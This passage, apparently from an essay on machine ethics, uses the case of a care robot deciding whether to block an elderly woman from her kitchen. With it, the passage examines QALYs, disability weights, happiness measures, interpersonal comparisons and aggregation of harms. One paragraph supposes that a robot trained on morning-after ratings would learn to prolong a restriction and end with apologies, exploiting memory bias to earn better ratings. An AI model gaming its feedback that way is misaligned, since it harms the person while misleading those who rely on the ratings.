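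A paired comparison is easier to answer than a time trade-off, but respondents to it judge which person is healthier, not which is better off. A widow in her first month of grief, or a woman whose robot has just locked her out of her kitchen, may be perfectly healthy even though she is worse off than before.

### Weights for depression, blindness and a broken hip

The table compares the weights in recent editions of the global study with those from *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, which used local people's judgements.

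| Condition | Global study | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate depression | 0.396 | 0.270 |
| Severe depression | 0.658 | 0.344 |
| Severe angina | 0.167 | 0.240 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.361 |

Severe depression counts as three and a half times as bad as blindness in the global study, but as slightly less bad than blindness in the household survey. Local circumstances may explain some of the difference, since blindness is presumably harder to live with where there is little help. But some of the local answers are hard to believe. Severe intellectual disability received a weight of 0.040, far below the 0.304 for borderline intellectual disability, which suggests that people misunderstood at least one of the descriptions.

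Weights from other studies vary just as much. *Review of disability weight studies* found weights for severe depression ranging from 0.147 to 0.83, and for paraplegia from 0.047 with treatment to 0.725. Among Dutch secondary school pupils, *Adolescent anxiety and depression* gives 0.24 for anxiety, 0.26 for depression and 0.30 for depression with suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts add surprisingly little to the weight for depression. A designer can therefore easily find published weights for psychological harm, but they can differ several-fold.

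The global study gives a newly broken hip a weight of 0.258. It gives anxiety disorders a weight of 0.030 if mild, 0.133 if moderate and 0.523 if severe. It has no weight for humiliation, so a designer would have to decide which of these conditions humiliation most resembles.

### The kitchen door in QALYs

The following figures are invented. Suppose that if Ruth walks to the kitchen without her frame, she has a 2% risk of a fracture that would cost her 0.3 QALY. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0060 QALY, or about two days of healthy life. Blocking the doorway cuts the risk to 0.2%, but it has a 30% chance of leaving her distressed for two weeks. If w is the weight of that distress, then:

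Loss from blocking = 0.002 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (2/52) × w ≈ 0.0006 + 0.0115w

| Weight of distress | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from blocking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0060 | 0.0018 | Block |
| 0.3 | 0.0060 | 0.0041 | Block |
| 0.5 | 0.0060 | 0.0064 | Do nothing |

The robot's choice changes at a weight of about 0.47, so the designer only needs to know whether the weight is above or below that point. The robot should block the doorway if Ruth's distress is like a moderate anxiety disorder and let her through if it is like a severe one.

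The flipping point depends heavily on the other figures, though. If the distress lasts two months instead of two weeks, the choice flips at about 0.11, so even moderate anxiety is enough to keep the door open. The 2% risk is also very high, since Ruth would break a bone about once every fifty walks. With both risks ten times lower, the choice flips at about 0.047.

### Fearing a condition and living with it

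A time trade-off measures how much people want to avoid a condition, which may not match how bad the condition feels. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls the first quantity decision utility and the second experienced utility, which is what Cloos wanted Utilibot 2.0 to use. *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health* (Dolan and Kahneman, 2008) argues that decision utility is unlikely to reveal much about what different experiences are like, and that economists should measure experience more directly.

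In his lecture *QALYs versus Experience*, Kahneman (2008) argues that asking a sighted person to trade years of life against blindness really measures fear. He describes a study of colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients with a colostomy reported almost the same mood as healthy people. But former patients, whose bowels had been reconnected, remembered the time as hell, and in time trade-offs they gave a colostomy twice the weight that current patients did. Both groups had lived with a colostomy, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a state by comparing it with a reference point, and the former patients were comparing it with normal health.

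Designers would face this problem if they asked about the kitchen. People who have always had access at night would see a blocked doorway as a loss, while people in a care home where the kitchen closes at six might see an open doorway as a gain. People usually weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so the two groups' answers could imply different weights for the same restriction.

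Dolan measured the gap between decision and experience. In an American survey, 1,173 people filled in the EQ-5D and rated their satisfaction with life. They also rated ten feelings from the previous day, such as calm, sadness and worry. Dolan calculated a mood score by subtracting the average rating of the negative feelings from that of the positive ones. He put life satisfaction and mood on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much each health problem lowered them, adjusting for income, age, employment and similar factors. The table compares his results with the older British weights from time trade-offs.

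| Problem | Time trade-off | Loss of life satisfaction | Loss of mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems walking | 0.15 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Moderate pain | 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Moderate anxiety or depression | 0.15 | 0.134 | 0.182 |

A year of moderate anxiety or depression is as bad as nine months of moderate pain when measured by time trade-off, nearly four years by mood, and more than six years by life satisfaction.

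Dolan and Robert Metcalfe published results from this survey in 2012. Dupret and McGuire, in *WELLBY-DALY conversions*, cite these results as showing that moderate mental health problems reduce life satisfaction ten times as much as moderate mobility problems, although the public would give up about as much to avoid either one. The tenfold figure is very uncertain. In Dolan's table, the estimated effect of walking problems is no larger than its standard error, so the true ratio could be as low as three, or walking problems might not reduce satisfaction at all. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Dolan & Metcalfe (2012)* lists a larger effect of moderate anxiety on life satisfaction, 0.24, and again no significant effect of walking problems.

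Part of the gap probably comes from the method. People who say they are depressed on one question tend to report sadness on the next, because the two questions overlap. Some people may also be gloomy by temperament and rate both their mood and their lives low. Dolan's British data help to check this, because they cover more than 19,000 people, many of whom answered in both 1999 and 2004. In a model that draws partly on differences between people, the worst level of mental health lowered life satisfaction by 0.190 and the worst level of physical functioning by 0.054. When Dolan compared each person's answers only with their own from another year, the figures were 0.143 and 0.072. The ratio fell from about 3.5 to 2, so mental health still mattered more, but by much less than the American figures suggest.

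The choice of questionnaire may explain more of the gap. *Subjective wellbeing versus utility* compared several questionnaires and found that the EQ-5D, which has only one question about mood, was among the worst at explaining differences in well-being. The AQoL-8D, which has much more psychological and social content, explained them fully. If the choice of questionnaire does contribute to the gap, people's preferences may reflect experience reasonably well once interviewers describe it properly.

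Newer time trade-offs have moved some way towards Dolan's results. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, researchers interviewed 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom to value a version of the questionnaire with five levels per question. The new weights put relatively more emphasis on anxiety and depression than the old ones did. Since 27 August 2026, NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, has required them in its standard analyses for adults. Dupret and McGuire also looked at data on 16 health conditions among people over 45 in 28 European countries, and concluded that the global study's weights understate mental illness. They work with the Happier Lives Institute, which promotes well-being measures, and admit that data for such conversions are scarce.

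### The same door by three methods

The methods differ enough to change what the robot does. Suppose that the risks are the same as before, that a fracture gives Ruth a year of moderate pain and some problems walking, and that her two weeks of distress are like moderate anxiety. The harm from the fracture is about 0.27 by time trade-off, close to the invented figure of 0.3. Adding up Dolan's American estimates gives only 0.037 for life satisfaction and 0.049 for mood.

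| Method | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from blocking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 0.0054 | 0.0023 | Block |
| Life satisfaction | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | Do nothing |
| Mood | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | Do nothing |

The three rows use different units, so the two losses can be compared only within a row. The robot bars the door if it uses the public's preferences and lets Ruth through if it uses either measure of happiness.

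But fractures sometimes kill old people. Suppose one fracture in twenty kills someone who would otherwise have lived for five more years with a life satisfaction of 0.7, about the British average in Dolan's data. This adds 0.05 × 5 × 0.7 = 0.175 to the loss from a fracture. Measured by life satisfaction, the loss is now 0.0042 if the robot does nothing and 0.0020 if it blocks the doorway, so it should block the doorway after all.

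That result assumes that being dead is as bad as the bottom of the satisfaction scale. Time trade-offs place death on their scale by asking people about it, but happiness surveys don't. Dolan proposes using the bottom of the scale for death, partly because so few people rate their lives that low (1.5% of answers in the British data). Someone else might think that a life rated 2 out of 10 is no better than being dead, in which case each lost year would count as a loss of 0.5 instead of 0.7. Happiness surveys give a better idea of what anxiety is like, but designers still have to decide by argument how bad death is.

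### Rating a life, a day or a memory

The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* (2025) recommends the question "How satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered from 0 to 10, as the most suitable measure of well-being, though not an ideal one. One point on this scale for one year equals one WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year. A Treasury discussion paper values one WELLBY at about £13,000, according to *About ‘subjective’ wellbeing and cost-effectiveness analysis in mental health*, a post by a British psychiatrist.

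The life-satisfaction question covers everything that affects a person's satisfaction, including things that health questionnaires omit. But the psychiatrist objects that a patient in a manic episode may rate her life 10 out of 10 while she is gravely ill and her family is distraught. A robot that relied on her answer would count treatment as a harm, because recovery would lower her score.

A home robot would more often have the opposite problem, since most of its decisions are too small to change how people rate their lives. Ruth may be furious at two in the morning and still rate her life a 7 at breakfast. To count that fury, designers would need ratings taken at the time.

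Kahneman warns that such ratings can be added up over time only if pain rated 4 is twice as bad as pain rated 2, which raw answers don't guarantee. If the scale meets that condition, five minutes of pain at level 2 are as bad as ten minutes at level 1, and the total is the area under a graph of pain against time.

If Ruth is asked the next day how bad the night was, her answer may not reflect how long it lasted, because people largely ignore duration when they remember an experience. Kahneman describes two men who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. One man's examination lasted 8 minutes and ended at a painful moment. The other's lasted 22 minutes and involved more pain in total, but ended gently. The first man remembered his as worse. In general, the average of the pain ratings at the worst moment and the last moment predicts such memories well.

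A robot that learned from morning-after ratings could exploit this without anyone intending it. Suppose it blocks the doorway for two minutes and Ruth goes back to bed at the height of her anger. If it blocked the doorway for twenty minutes and spent the last ten apologising, she might remember the night as better and give it a higher rating, so the robot would learn to do that even though it made her night worse.

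### Which measure a utilitarian should use

The choice between experienced utility and decision utility depends partly on which theory of welfare the designer accepts. A hedonist should want experienced utility, measured as it happens, because decision utility is useful to them only as a predictor of experience, and it is often a bad one. A desire theorist has more reason to use decision utility, but not necessarily that of strangers who have only imagined the condition. An objective-list theorist may find that both measures omit something, such as Ruth's loss of the liberty to walk around her own house, once she has stopped minding that loss.

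The most common reason for distrusting measures of happiness is that people adapt. If Ruth gets used to the barred door, her mood recovers and the robot records little harm. Dolan replies that giving extra weight to people who adapt means giving less to people who don't, even though they are suffering more. This argument is strong when two patients compete for one treatment, but weaker when the robot itself imposes the restriction, since nobody else has to suffer for Ruth to keep using her kitchen.

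Preferences may also contain information that happiness questions miss. *Thinking about it* used the same survey of 1,173 Americans and found that people's time trade-offs were related to how often and how intensely they had negative thoughts about their health. The paper suggests that none of the proposed methods may capture these thoughts very well. *Are subjective well-being measures any better than decision utility measures?* accepts many criticisms of time trade-offs but finds no definitive evidence that well-being measures are better.

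The Dutch public seems unwilling to rely on happiness alone. In *Health or Happiness?*, 1,015 people chose between groups of patients who differed in health and happiness. About half were willing to favour one group on these grounds, and they gave somewhat more weight to gains in health. A utilitarian need not follow them, because people's views on whom to treat may reflect ideas about fairness or the role of doctors as well as welfare.

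One compromise is to inform people better before asking for their preferences. Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013), in *Sick but satisfied*, ran time trade-offs that described a condition together with a level of satisfaction with life or health. The robot's designers could do the same by telling people how owners of earlier models felt after a month of barred doors. This would suit a desire theorist, who wants to know what people prefer when they understand the options. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* similarly argues that if members of the public set the weights, they must clearly understand how patients with the condition rate their own lives.

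Reports from people who have lived with a similar restriction are the best starting point for estimating Ruth's distress, since a fortnight's distress is bad mainly because of how it feels. For her risk of dying, the robot has to rely on something more like preferences. Kahneman thinks that no single measure of utility is sufficient, so a robot can run its calculation with several. If it gets the same answer each time, the choice of measure doesn't matter. If the answer changes, as it did in the table, the robot should follow Ruth's own view of the trade-off, ideally one she gave when asked beforehand.

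### Official prices for fear and injury

Governments already put money values on both kinds of harm, but for purposes that affect the figures. In England and Wales, the Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021 fix compensation for minor neck injuries in road accidents, with and without a minor psychological injury. These are some of the original amounts, which ministers raised by about 15% in 2025:

| Duration | Whiplash alone | With minor psychological injury | Difference |
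|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £240 | £260 | £20 |
| 9 to 12 months | £1,320 | £1,390 | £70 |
| 18 to 24 months | £4,215 | £4,345 | £130 |

In the first row, the neck injury is worth 12 times as much as the psychological injury, and in the last row 32 times as much. There is no obvious reason why fear should matter less, relative to neck pain, the longer an injury lasts. Ministers introduced the tariff to reduce the cost of whiplash claims, and so of car insurance, not to measure welfare.

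The amounts also conflict with the Treasury paper's figure of £13,000 per WELLBY. If a minor psychological injury lowered someone's life satisfaction by only half a point for three months, the loss would be worth 0.5 × 0.25 × £13,000 = £1,625, about 80 times the £20 in the tariff.

Britain's Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme of 2012 pays victims of violent crime £1,000 for a disabling mental injury that lasts between 6 and 28 weeks, if a psychiatrist or clinical psychologist confirms it. Ruth's two weeks of distress would be worth nothing on this scale. The scheme pays the full amount only for a victim's most serious injury, then 30% for the second and 15% for the third. This limits the scheme's spending, but a robot that copied it would count Ruth's humiliation at no more than 30% of its value whenever she also had a fracture.

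The Home Office's estimates come closer to what the robot needs, because officials use them to judge whether a policy prevents enough harm to justify its cost. *The Economic and Social Costs of Crime* (2018) puts the average physical and emotional harm of a violent crime at £8,240 if it injures the victim and £2,810 if it doesn't. The second figure must be almost entirely emotional harm, so fear and distress without injury count for about a third as much as an injury and the distress that comes with it. The estimates multiply the chance of each injury or emotional reaction by its health-state weight, its duration and the money value of a healthy year. Any error in the weights therefore carries over into the estimates, so a designer can't use them as independent evidence for the weights.

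### Harms that may not be comparable

Some philosophers would reject all these exchange rates because they think certain harms are not comparable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. The usual argument for this involves a small improvement. Suppose Ruth can't say whether two weeks of humiliation is worse than a broken wrist. If the two were equally bad, the humiliation would be worse than a fracture that healed a day sooner. But she still can't say which of those is worse, so it seems the original two were never equal.

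A defender of the single scale can reply that Ruth is just uncertain. She might be unable to tell which of two crowded rooms holds more people, even after one person leaves, although each room holds a definite number. So the harms may be comparable despite her hesitation. The example doesn't prove that they are, though, because someone can count the people in a room, whereas nobody has found a way to measure humiliation that settles every dispute about it.

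In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz notes that many people would refuse even to consider how much money they would take to give up a friend, and he thinks this refusal is part of being a friend. Ruth might feel the same about her dignity, and be insulted to learn that her robot values it at 0.0115w. A utilitarian can add the insult to the sum as a further harm, but Ruth would be objecting to having her dignity included in the sum at all.

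The standard reply is that the robot compares the harms whatever it does. Blocking the doorway in the example implies a weight below 0.47 for her distress, and doing nothing implies a weight above 0.47. As it stands, this reply doesn't show that the robot has compared the harms, because a robot that tossed a coin would also do one or the other without comparing a fracture with a humiliation.

The reply is much stronger when the robot makes many choices. Suppose that, per 1,000 nights, blocking the kitchen doorway prevents one fracture and causes ten humiliations, while blocking the top of the stairs prevents two fractures and also causes ten humiliations. A robot with no consistent exchange rate between the two harms might block the kitchen and leave the stairs open. Blocking only the stairs instead would spare its owners one more fracture and cause the same number of humiliations, so the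 first policy is worse even if the two harms are incomparable.

So a robot needs to be consistent even if no single exchange rate is correct. If bodily and psychological harm are incomparable, many rates could be equally defensible, such as any weight for Ruth's distress between 0.2 and 0.6. She goes into her kitchen only if the weight is above 0.47, and on this view no further research would show whether she should go in. The designers would have to pick a weight or let Ruth pick it.

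## Adding harms across different people

Ruth can decide how much dignity she would give up to avoid breaking her hip, but nobody can weigh her humiliation against her daughter's interrupted sleep in the same way, because nobody experiences both.

Suppose Ruth has taken out her hearing aids and can't hear a spoken warning, so the robot must either wake her daughter or block the doorway. With the invented figures from the first kitchen calculation, waking the daughter causes 5 points of harm: 2 for the remaining risk of a fall, 2 for Ruth's embarrassment and 1 for the daughter's lost sleep. Blocking the doorway causes 7, including 6 for Ruth's humiliation. But the daughter starts work at seven, and once awake she lies there worrying about how her mother will manage next winter. If the harm to her is 4 points instead of 1, the totals are 8 and 7, and the robot should block the doorway. The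 robot therefore has to know how a point of harm to the daughter compares with a point of harm to Ruth.

### No test of one mind against another

Each woman's choices can show how her harms compare with one another. If Ruth has no preference between certain embarrassment and a one-in-three chance of finding the doorway blocked, a blocked doorway is three times as bad for her as the embarrassment. But the size of the unit used to measure each woman's harms is arbitrary, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains. If we multiplied all the daughter's numbers by ten, they would describe her preferences just as well.

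Bentham himself acknowledged the difficulty of adding up different people's happiness, saying that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore, 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). He did it anyway because he thought political reasoning would otherwise come to a standstill.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no evidence could settle such comparisons. Observers who disagree about what a man prefers can ask him or watch what he does. But asking can't settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000, because both men may claim to get more. Testing their blood wouldn't settle it either, since that would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". By the same argument, wristbands could show whether Ruth or her daughter sweats more, but not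 which of them suffers more.

Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. He wrote that people could call this hateful but couldn't show it was false. He thought the opposite assumption, that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction, was also a convention.

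Robbins still accepted comparisons between people. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, published by an institute whose own school of economics rejects such comparisons, quotes his 1938 clarification. He called his politics "provisional utilitarianism" and thought economists should assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, provided they admitted that the justification was "more ethical than scientific". The robot's designers could do the same. But many economists became hostile to such comparisons altogether, a bias that Ng (1997) argues they should reverse.

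The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks that philosophers and economists have greatly exaggerated the difficulty. A man with a spare concert ticket asks himself which of his friends would enjoy it most, and he can answer wrongly without the question being meaningless. Harsanyi also narrows what a utilitarian has to compare. Ruth may be unhappier than her daughter in general, but the sum depends only on how much each of them would gain or lose tonight. He describes the comparison with a formula:

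Uᵢ(A) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the position of person i in situation A, and Rᵢ is the list of traits that her genes, upbringing and experience have given her. V is the set of psychological laws that determine a person's utility from her position and traits, and it is the same function for everybody. If the robot knew V, it could use Ruth's traits and her daughter's to calculate both losses in the same unit. Harsanyi admits that people know very little about V and will make significant mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds.

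However, the robot would have to learn V from what people say and do. Suppose Ruth rates her night 4 out of 10 for distress and her daughter rates hers 8. The daughter may have suffered twice as much, or she may just use higher numbers, and each explanation fits a different version of V. Harsanyi's view is still reasonable because people are alike in many ways that don't depend on ratings. Both women have human nervous systems, and a lost night leaves both of them slow and irritable the next day. It would be surprising if one of them suffered a hundred times as much as the other, but two or three times as much is plausible.

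Harsanyi recognises that he cannot always judge other people's experiences. If some people claim to get great enjoyment from an obscure kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy, he may be unable to tell whether they enjoy it or deceive themselves. Almost anyone can imagine the ordinary misery of broken sleep. Ruth's humiliation may be harder to judge, as with the abstract art, because it depends on what fifty years of running her own kitchen mean to her.

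### The same top and bottom for everyone

One proposed fix is the zero-one rule, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended in 1995. According to *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a summary of his paper, the best thing in each person's ranking gets a 1 and the worst gets a 0. He argues from a desire theory of welfare, under which two people at the top of their own rankings have everything they could want, so neither can be better off than the other. The rule works only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom. If someone can always imagine something worse, no outcome on their scale gets the 0.

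The zero-one rule misleads when people differ in imagination. Ruth spent her working life on hospital wards and can picture far worse lives than her daughter can. Suppose we somehow knew that a blocked doorway and a broken night's sleep were equally bad, at 2 units each, and that the range from the worst life to the best each woman can imagine was 400 units for Ruth and 100 for her daughter. Under the rule, the blocked doorway counts as 2/400 = 0.005 for Ruth, and the broken night counts as 2/100 = 0.02 for her daughter. The robot would block Ruth's way on three nights rather than wake her daughter once, just because Ruth can imagine worse lives.

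Hausman accepts a similar consequence. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* reports that his rule rates people as worse off if they are good at imagining bliss and better off if they are good at imagining misery. He takes this as a reason to doubt that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. A designer who needs a number could equally take it as a reason to doubt the rule.

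Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of. Scaling only the options available tonight would be simpler, but a daughter who would just turn over and go back to sleep could then lose as many points as a mother in tears. Scaling each decision separately can also lead a robot to choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A, as *Statistical normalization methods* shows for the parallel problem of comparing moral theories.

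The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules look just as fair. For example, one could set each person's worst option to 0 and make the utilities of all their options add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favours equalising the variance, which measures how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. The QALY depends on a similar convention, since it counts a year of full health the same for everybody. These conventions give people an equal say without measuring who suffers more.

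### The easily distressed and the stoical

Bodily harm is easier to compare between people than psychological harm. A surgeon can see on an X-ray that two women have the same fracture, and although one may bear it better, neither is likely to welcome it. But the same blocked doorway can humiliate Ruth and reassure Ellen, and no scan can measure how strongly each of them feels.

Suppose Ruth loses 2 points each night the robot blocks the doorway, her daughter loses 2 points each night it wakes her, and everything else is equal. Ruth grew up in a family where nobody complained, so she reports a loss of 1 point. Her daughter reports 3. The robot therefore blocks the doorway every night, and after a year Ruth has lost 730 points and her daughter none. If the robot had alternated, each would have lost 365. The daughter may not have lied, but once she notices that reporting a larger loss lets her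 sleep, she has a reason to exaggerate.

Better measurement would correct the reports but wouldn't make the result fairer. Suppose the daughter really does suffer three times as much as Ruth. Blocking the doorway every night then produces the smallest total loss, because the sum doesn't account for who bears the loss. Robert Nozick described an extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the "utility monster", a creature that gains so much more from other people's sacrifices than they lose that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. In a household, a much smaller difference is enough to cause the same problem. If one member of a family of five suffers six times as much as each of the others from any inconvenience, the robot will side with her against all four every time.

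A utilitarian can reply that real people differ from one another much less than Nozick's monster differs from its victims. If the daughter dreads being woken because she has an anxiety disorder, treating it may do more good than arranging the house around it, and a robot that added up the effects over a year should suggest treatment. But the daughter may wait months for treatment, and Ruth stays out of her kitchen in the meantime.

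Ignoring sensitivity, as the convention of equal capacities would require, is no better. The robot would then speak as loudly in the dark to a woman who survived a burglary as to anyone else. A designer could instead adjust for only part of the difference in people's reports. If half of the variation reflects real differences in suffering and the other half reflects how people talk, the best guess for someone who reports three times the average is that she suffers twice the average. Someone who reports a third of the average probably suffers about two-thirds of it. This gives stoical people more weight than their reports alone would, while still giving sensitive people more than the average. But the designer would need evidence that "half" is right, which raises Robbins's objection again.

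To discourage exaggeration, the robot could give each woman 100 points a month to spread over the nights as she likes. Calling one night unbearable would then leave her fewer points for the others. This is close to the alternative that Sen mentions, and it shares a weakness with the zero-one rule. Ruth and her daughter get 100 points each even if the daughter has little at stake that month and Ruth has a great deal.

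### A thousand bad days and one broken hip

The results get stranger when the robot adds harms across many people. Suppose a day of mild distress has a health-state weight of 0.1 and a fracture causes a loss of 0.3 QALY, as in the last set of calculations. Each distressed person then loses 0.1/365, or about 0.00027 QALY, so the distress of 1,095 people equals one fracture and that of 1,096 outweighs it. Suppose Ruth is about to step onto a wet floor and break her hip. The robot can stop her only by setting off the alarm for her whole housing estate, which would leave 1,096 neighbours mildly distressed for a day. If the robot adds up QALYs, it should let her fall.

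Most people would probably want the robot to sound the alarm, because no neighbour would suffer anything nearly as bad as a hip injury. The philosopher John Taurek denied that different people's losses add up to a larger loss that matters, since nobody suffers the total. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) considers what he would say about a choice between sparing five people a pain of size x each and sparing one person a pain of size 5x. A robot that added up pain would rank the two options equally. Taurek says only that the larger pain is a more "natural" focus of concern, and he doesn't commit himself to helping the one person, although one would expect him to.

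In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defends adding harms across people, arguing that enough mild headaches can be worse than a death. One of his arguments starts from the claim that a single terrible harm seems less bad than a large number of slightly milder harms. Those seem less bad than a still larger number of harms that are slightly milder again, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either identify a step at which no number of the milder harms would be worse, or hold that A can be worse than B and B worse than C without A being worse than C.

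Norcross also appeals to speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would save lives, but most people don't think it wrong to allow faster driving for convenience. This suggests that people already let many small benefits outweigh some deaths.

Speed limits differ from Ruth's alarm, however, because most of the people at risk also enjoy the convenience. Suppose a manufacturer is considering making its robots run a frightening safety drill. The drill would upset 1,096 owners for a day each and prevent one of them from breaking a hip, but nobody knows which one. Each owner could sensibly accept a 1-in-1,096 chance of a broken hip to avoid a day's distress, so adding up the harms gives the same answer each of them would choose for herself. With the alarm, Ruth bears the whole loss and gets nothing in return. Norcross could reply that one owner will break her hip if the manufacturer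 drops the drill, and that it will hurt just as much even though nobody knew beforehand who she would be. Still, because everyone affected would agree with the result, there is good reason to trust the sum more when designers choose settings for thousands of robots than when one robot decides about one woman on a wet floor.

Frances Kamm resists adding up small harms. In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), she considers a rescuer who can save either one person's life or another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Adding up the benefits favours the second option, because both save one life and the second also cures a sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat is irrelevant when lives are at stake, and that it shouldn't deprive the first person of an equal chance of rescue. Grau cites a later paper in which Kamm similarly writes that, even with animals, people think it wrong to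 inflict great suffering on one in order to slightly reduce the suffering of many others.

Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). On his view, the robot should add up claims to its help, but only those serious enough to compete with the strongest claim on the other side. A harm is serious enough if a person could permissibly avoid it herself instead of saving a stranger from the greater harm. It would be wrong for a neighbour to refuse a day's mild distress to save Ruth's hip, so such distress doesn't compete with a fracture, however many neighbours would suffer it. She might permissibly refuse two weeks of humiliation. Because the test depends on how serious a harm is and not on whether it is bodily, severe depression could compete with a fracture even though a grazed knee could not.

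The main objection is that the robot's choice between two options can then depend on a third that it doesn't take. Suppose it can prevent only one of these harms:

| Harm | People | QALYs lost by each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken hip | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two weeks of humiliation, with a weight of 0.3 | 100 | 0.0115 | 1.15 |
| A day of mild distress | 10,000 | 0.00027 | 2.74 |

Suppose also that a day's distress is serious enough to weigh against the humiliation but not against the broken hip. If the robot can prevent only the humiliation or the distress, it should prevent the distress, because 2.74 is more than 1.15. If it could also prevent the broken hip, the distress no longer counts and the robot should prevent the humiliation. The hip breaks in both cases, so it is odd that the option of saving it should determine which of the other two groups the robot helps. Voorhoeve accepts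 this because he holds that the other options affect which claims are relevant. His answer is consistent, but it makes the robot's behaviour hard to predict.

Risk makes this harder, because on most nights the robot compares certain distress with a small chance of a fracture. If it treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of a broken hip as seriously as an actual broken hip, mild distress could never count against it, and the robot could never let anyone do anything slightly dangerous. If it multiplies the harm of the fracture by its probability first, the risk counts for only 0.0003 QALY, about the same as a day's mild distress, and people like Ruth lose most of their protection.

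### Counting heads

A designer could avoid weights by having the robot minimise the number of people it harms. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers 98 simulated dilemmas in which a designer can test a robot on such a rule. Most are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people unless somebody intervenes. In one, five people die if the robot does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track.

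The software records whether each character has been harmed, as a yes or no, and how many characters stand at that spot. One way of scoring the robot, called the Utility chain, gives first priority to minimising the number of humans harmed, then animals, then robots. At Rosen and colleagues' example setting, their formula gives these aims weights of 20,200 for humans, 200 for animals and 1 for robots. A drop of one percentage point in the share of humans harmed therefore counts for more than sparing all the animals and robots.

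Machines can learn to follow such a ranking. In the standard dilemma with a lever, a program trained only to reach its destination scored 0.037 out of 1, and one that also lost reward for moral violations scored 0.935. These scores measure how well each program follows the ranking, so they aren't evidence that the ranking is good.

Counting the people harmed gives extreme answers in Ruth's kitchen, because a fright counts either as much as a fracture or not at all. If only bodily harm counts, the robot blocks the doorway, as it did in the first calculation. If any distress counts, the robot does nothing and lets Ruth risk her hip, because blocking the doorway, waking the daughter or speaking in the dark would each harm at least one person for certain. On the housing estate, it took 1,096 distressed neighbours to outweigh Ruth's hip in the QALY sum, but it takes only two when the robot counts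 heads.

The simulation also leaves out survivors' feelings. It counts a bystander whom the robot shoves to a safe square as unharmed, however terrified he is, and it doesn't include grief for the dead. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework omits emotion and social context. They also offer other rankings, which put avoiding direct, personal harm above the number of victims. Under one of these, the robot should pull the lever and let three people die rather than push one man to his death.

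### Integrity and justice

That preference for the lever is hard to explain if only totals matter, but it fits an objection to utilitarianism that Grau thinks applies to robots too. He separates it from Bernard Williams's integrity objection, which is that under utilitarianism an agent may have to set aside the projects and attachments that make her life her own. The integrity objection has little force against a robot without such attachments, and Grau suggests that it may be wrong to build a robot with commitments it would then have to suppress.

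The objection from justice concerns the people the robot affects, so redesigning the robot can't remove it. Grau relies on John Rawls, who objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians make choices for a whole society the way one person makes choices for herself. Ruth can sensibly accept a painful operation now to walk better next year, because she is the one who benefits. If the robot lets her break her hip so that her neighbours have a calm day, their gain doesn't make up for her loss. Grau gives the standard example of a doctor who kills one healthy, lonely patient and uses his organs to save five others. It makes no difference to the victim whether the doctor is a human or a machine. Grau concludes that robots should not treat people as utilitarians would, although utilitarianism might suit how sentient robots without individual identities treat one another.

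Utilitarians have an answer to Rawls. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* points out that many arguments for utilitarianism don't treat society as one big person. A utilitarian can agree that nobody compensates Ruth and still hold that her neighbours' suffering is as real as hers, and that there is more of it. This defends utilitarianism against the charge that it treats different people as one, but it doesn't make the result for Ruth any easier to accept.

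An essay on the website Reducing Suffering tries to avoid such results by having machines satisfy preferences. It argues that a machine built to satisfy preferences as fully as possible won't take one person's organs to save five if nobody wants it to. This works when everybody agrees. But the essay also allows stronger preferences to override weaker ones, and 1,096 neighbours may well prefer an undisturbed night. Ruth's wish for fair treatment would be one more preference in the sum, so it would protect her only as long as enough of her neighbours shared it.

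## Alternatives to a single sum: fixed limits, duties and design reviews

If the mild distress of 1,096 neighbours can outweigh Ruth's broken hip in a single sum, a designer may want another way to protect her, such as a fixed limit on risk. The robot would discard every action that leaves anyone with more than a set risk of serious harm, then choose among the rest. Ruth would certainly break her hip if the robot stayed silent, so it would have to sound the alarm, however many neighbours that mildly upset.

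### Limits before totals

In the kitchen, the designers might set one limit for falls and another for psychological injury, such as a lasting fear of walking. The robot would then choose the action a with the highest EU(a), provided that:

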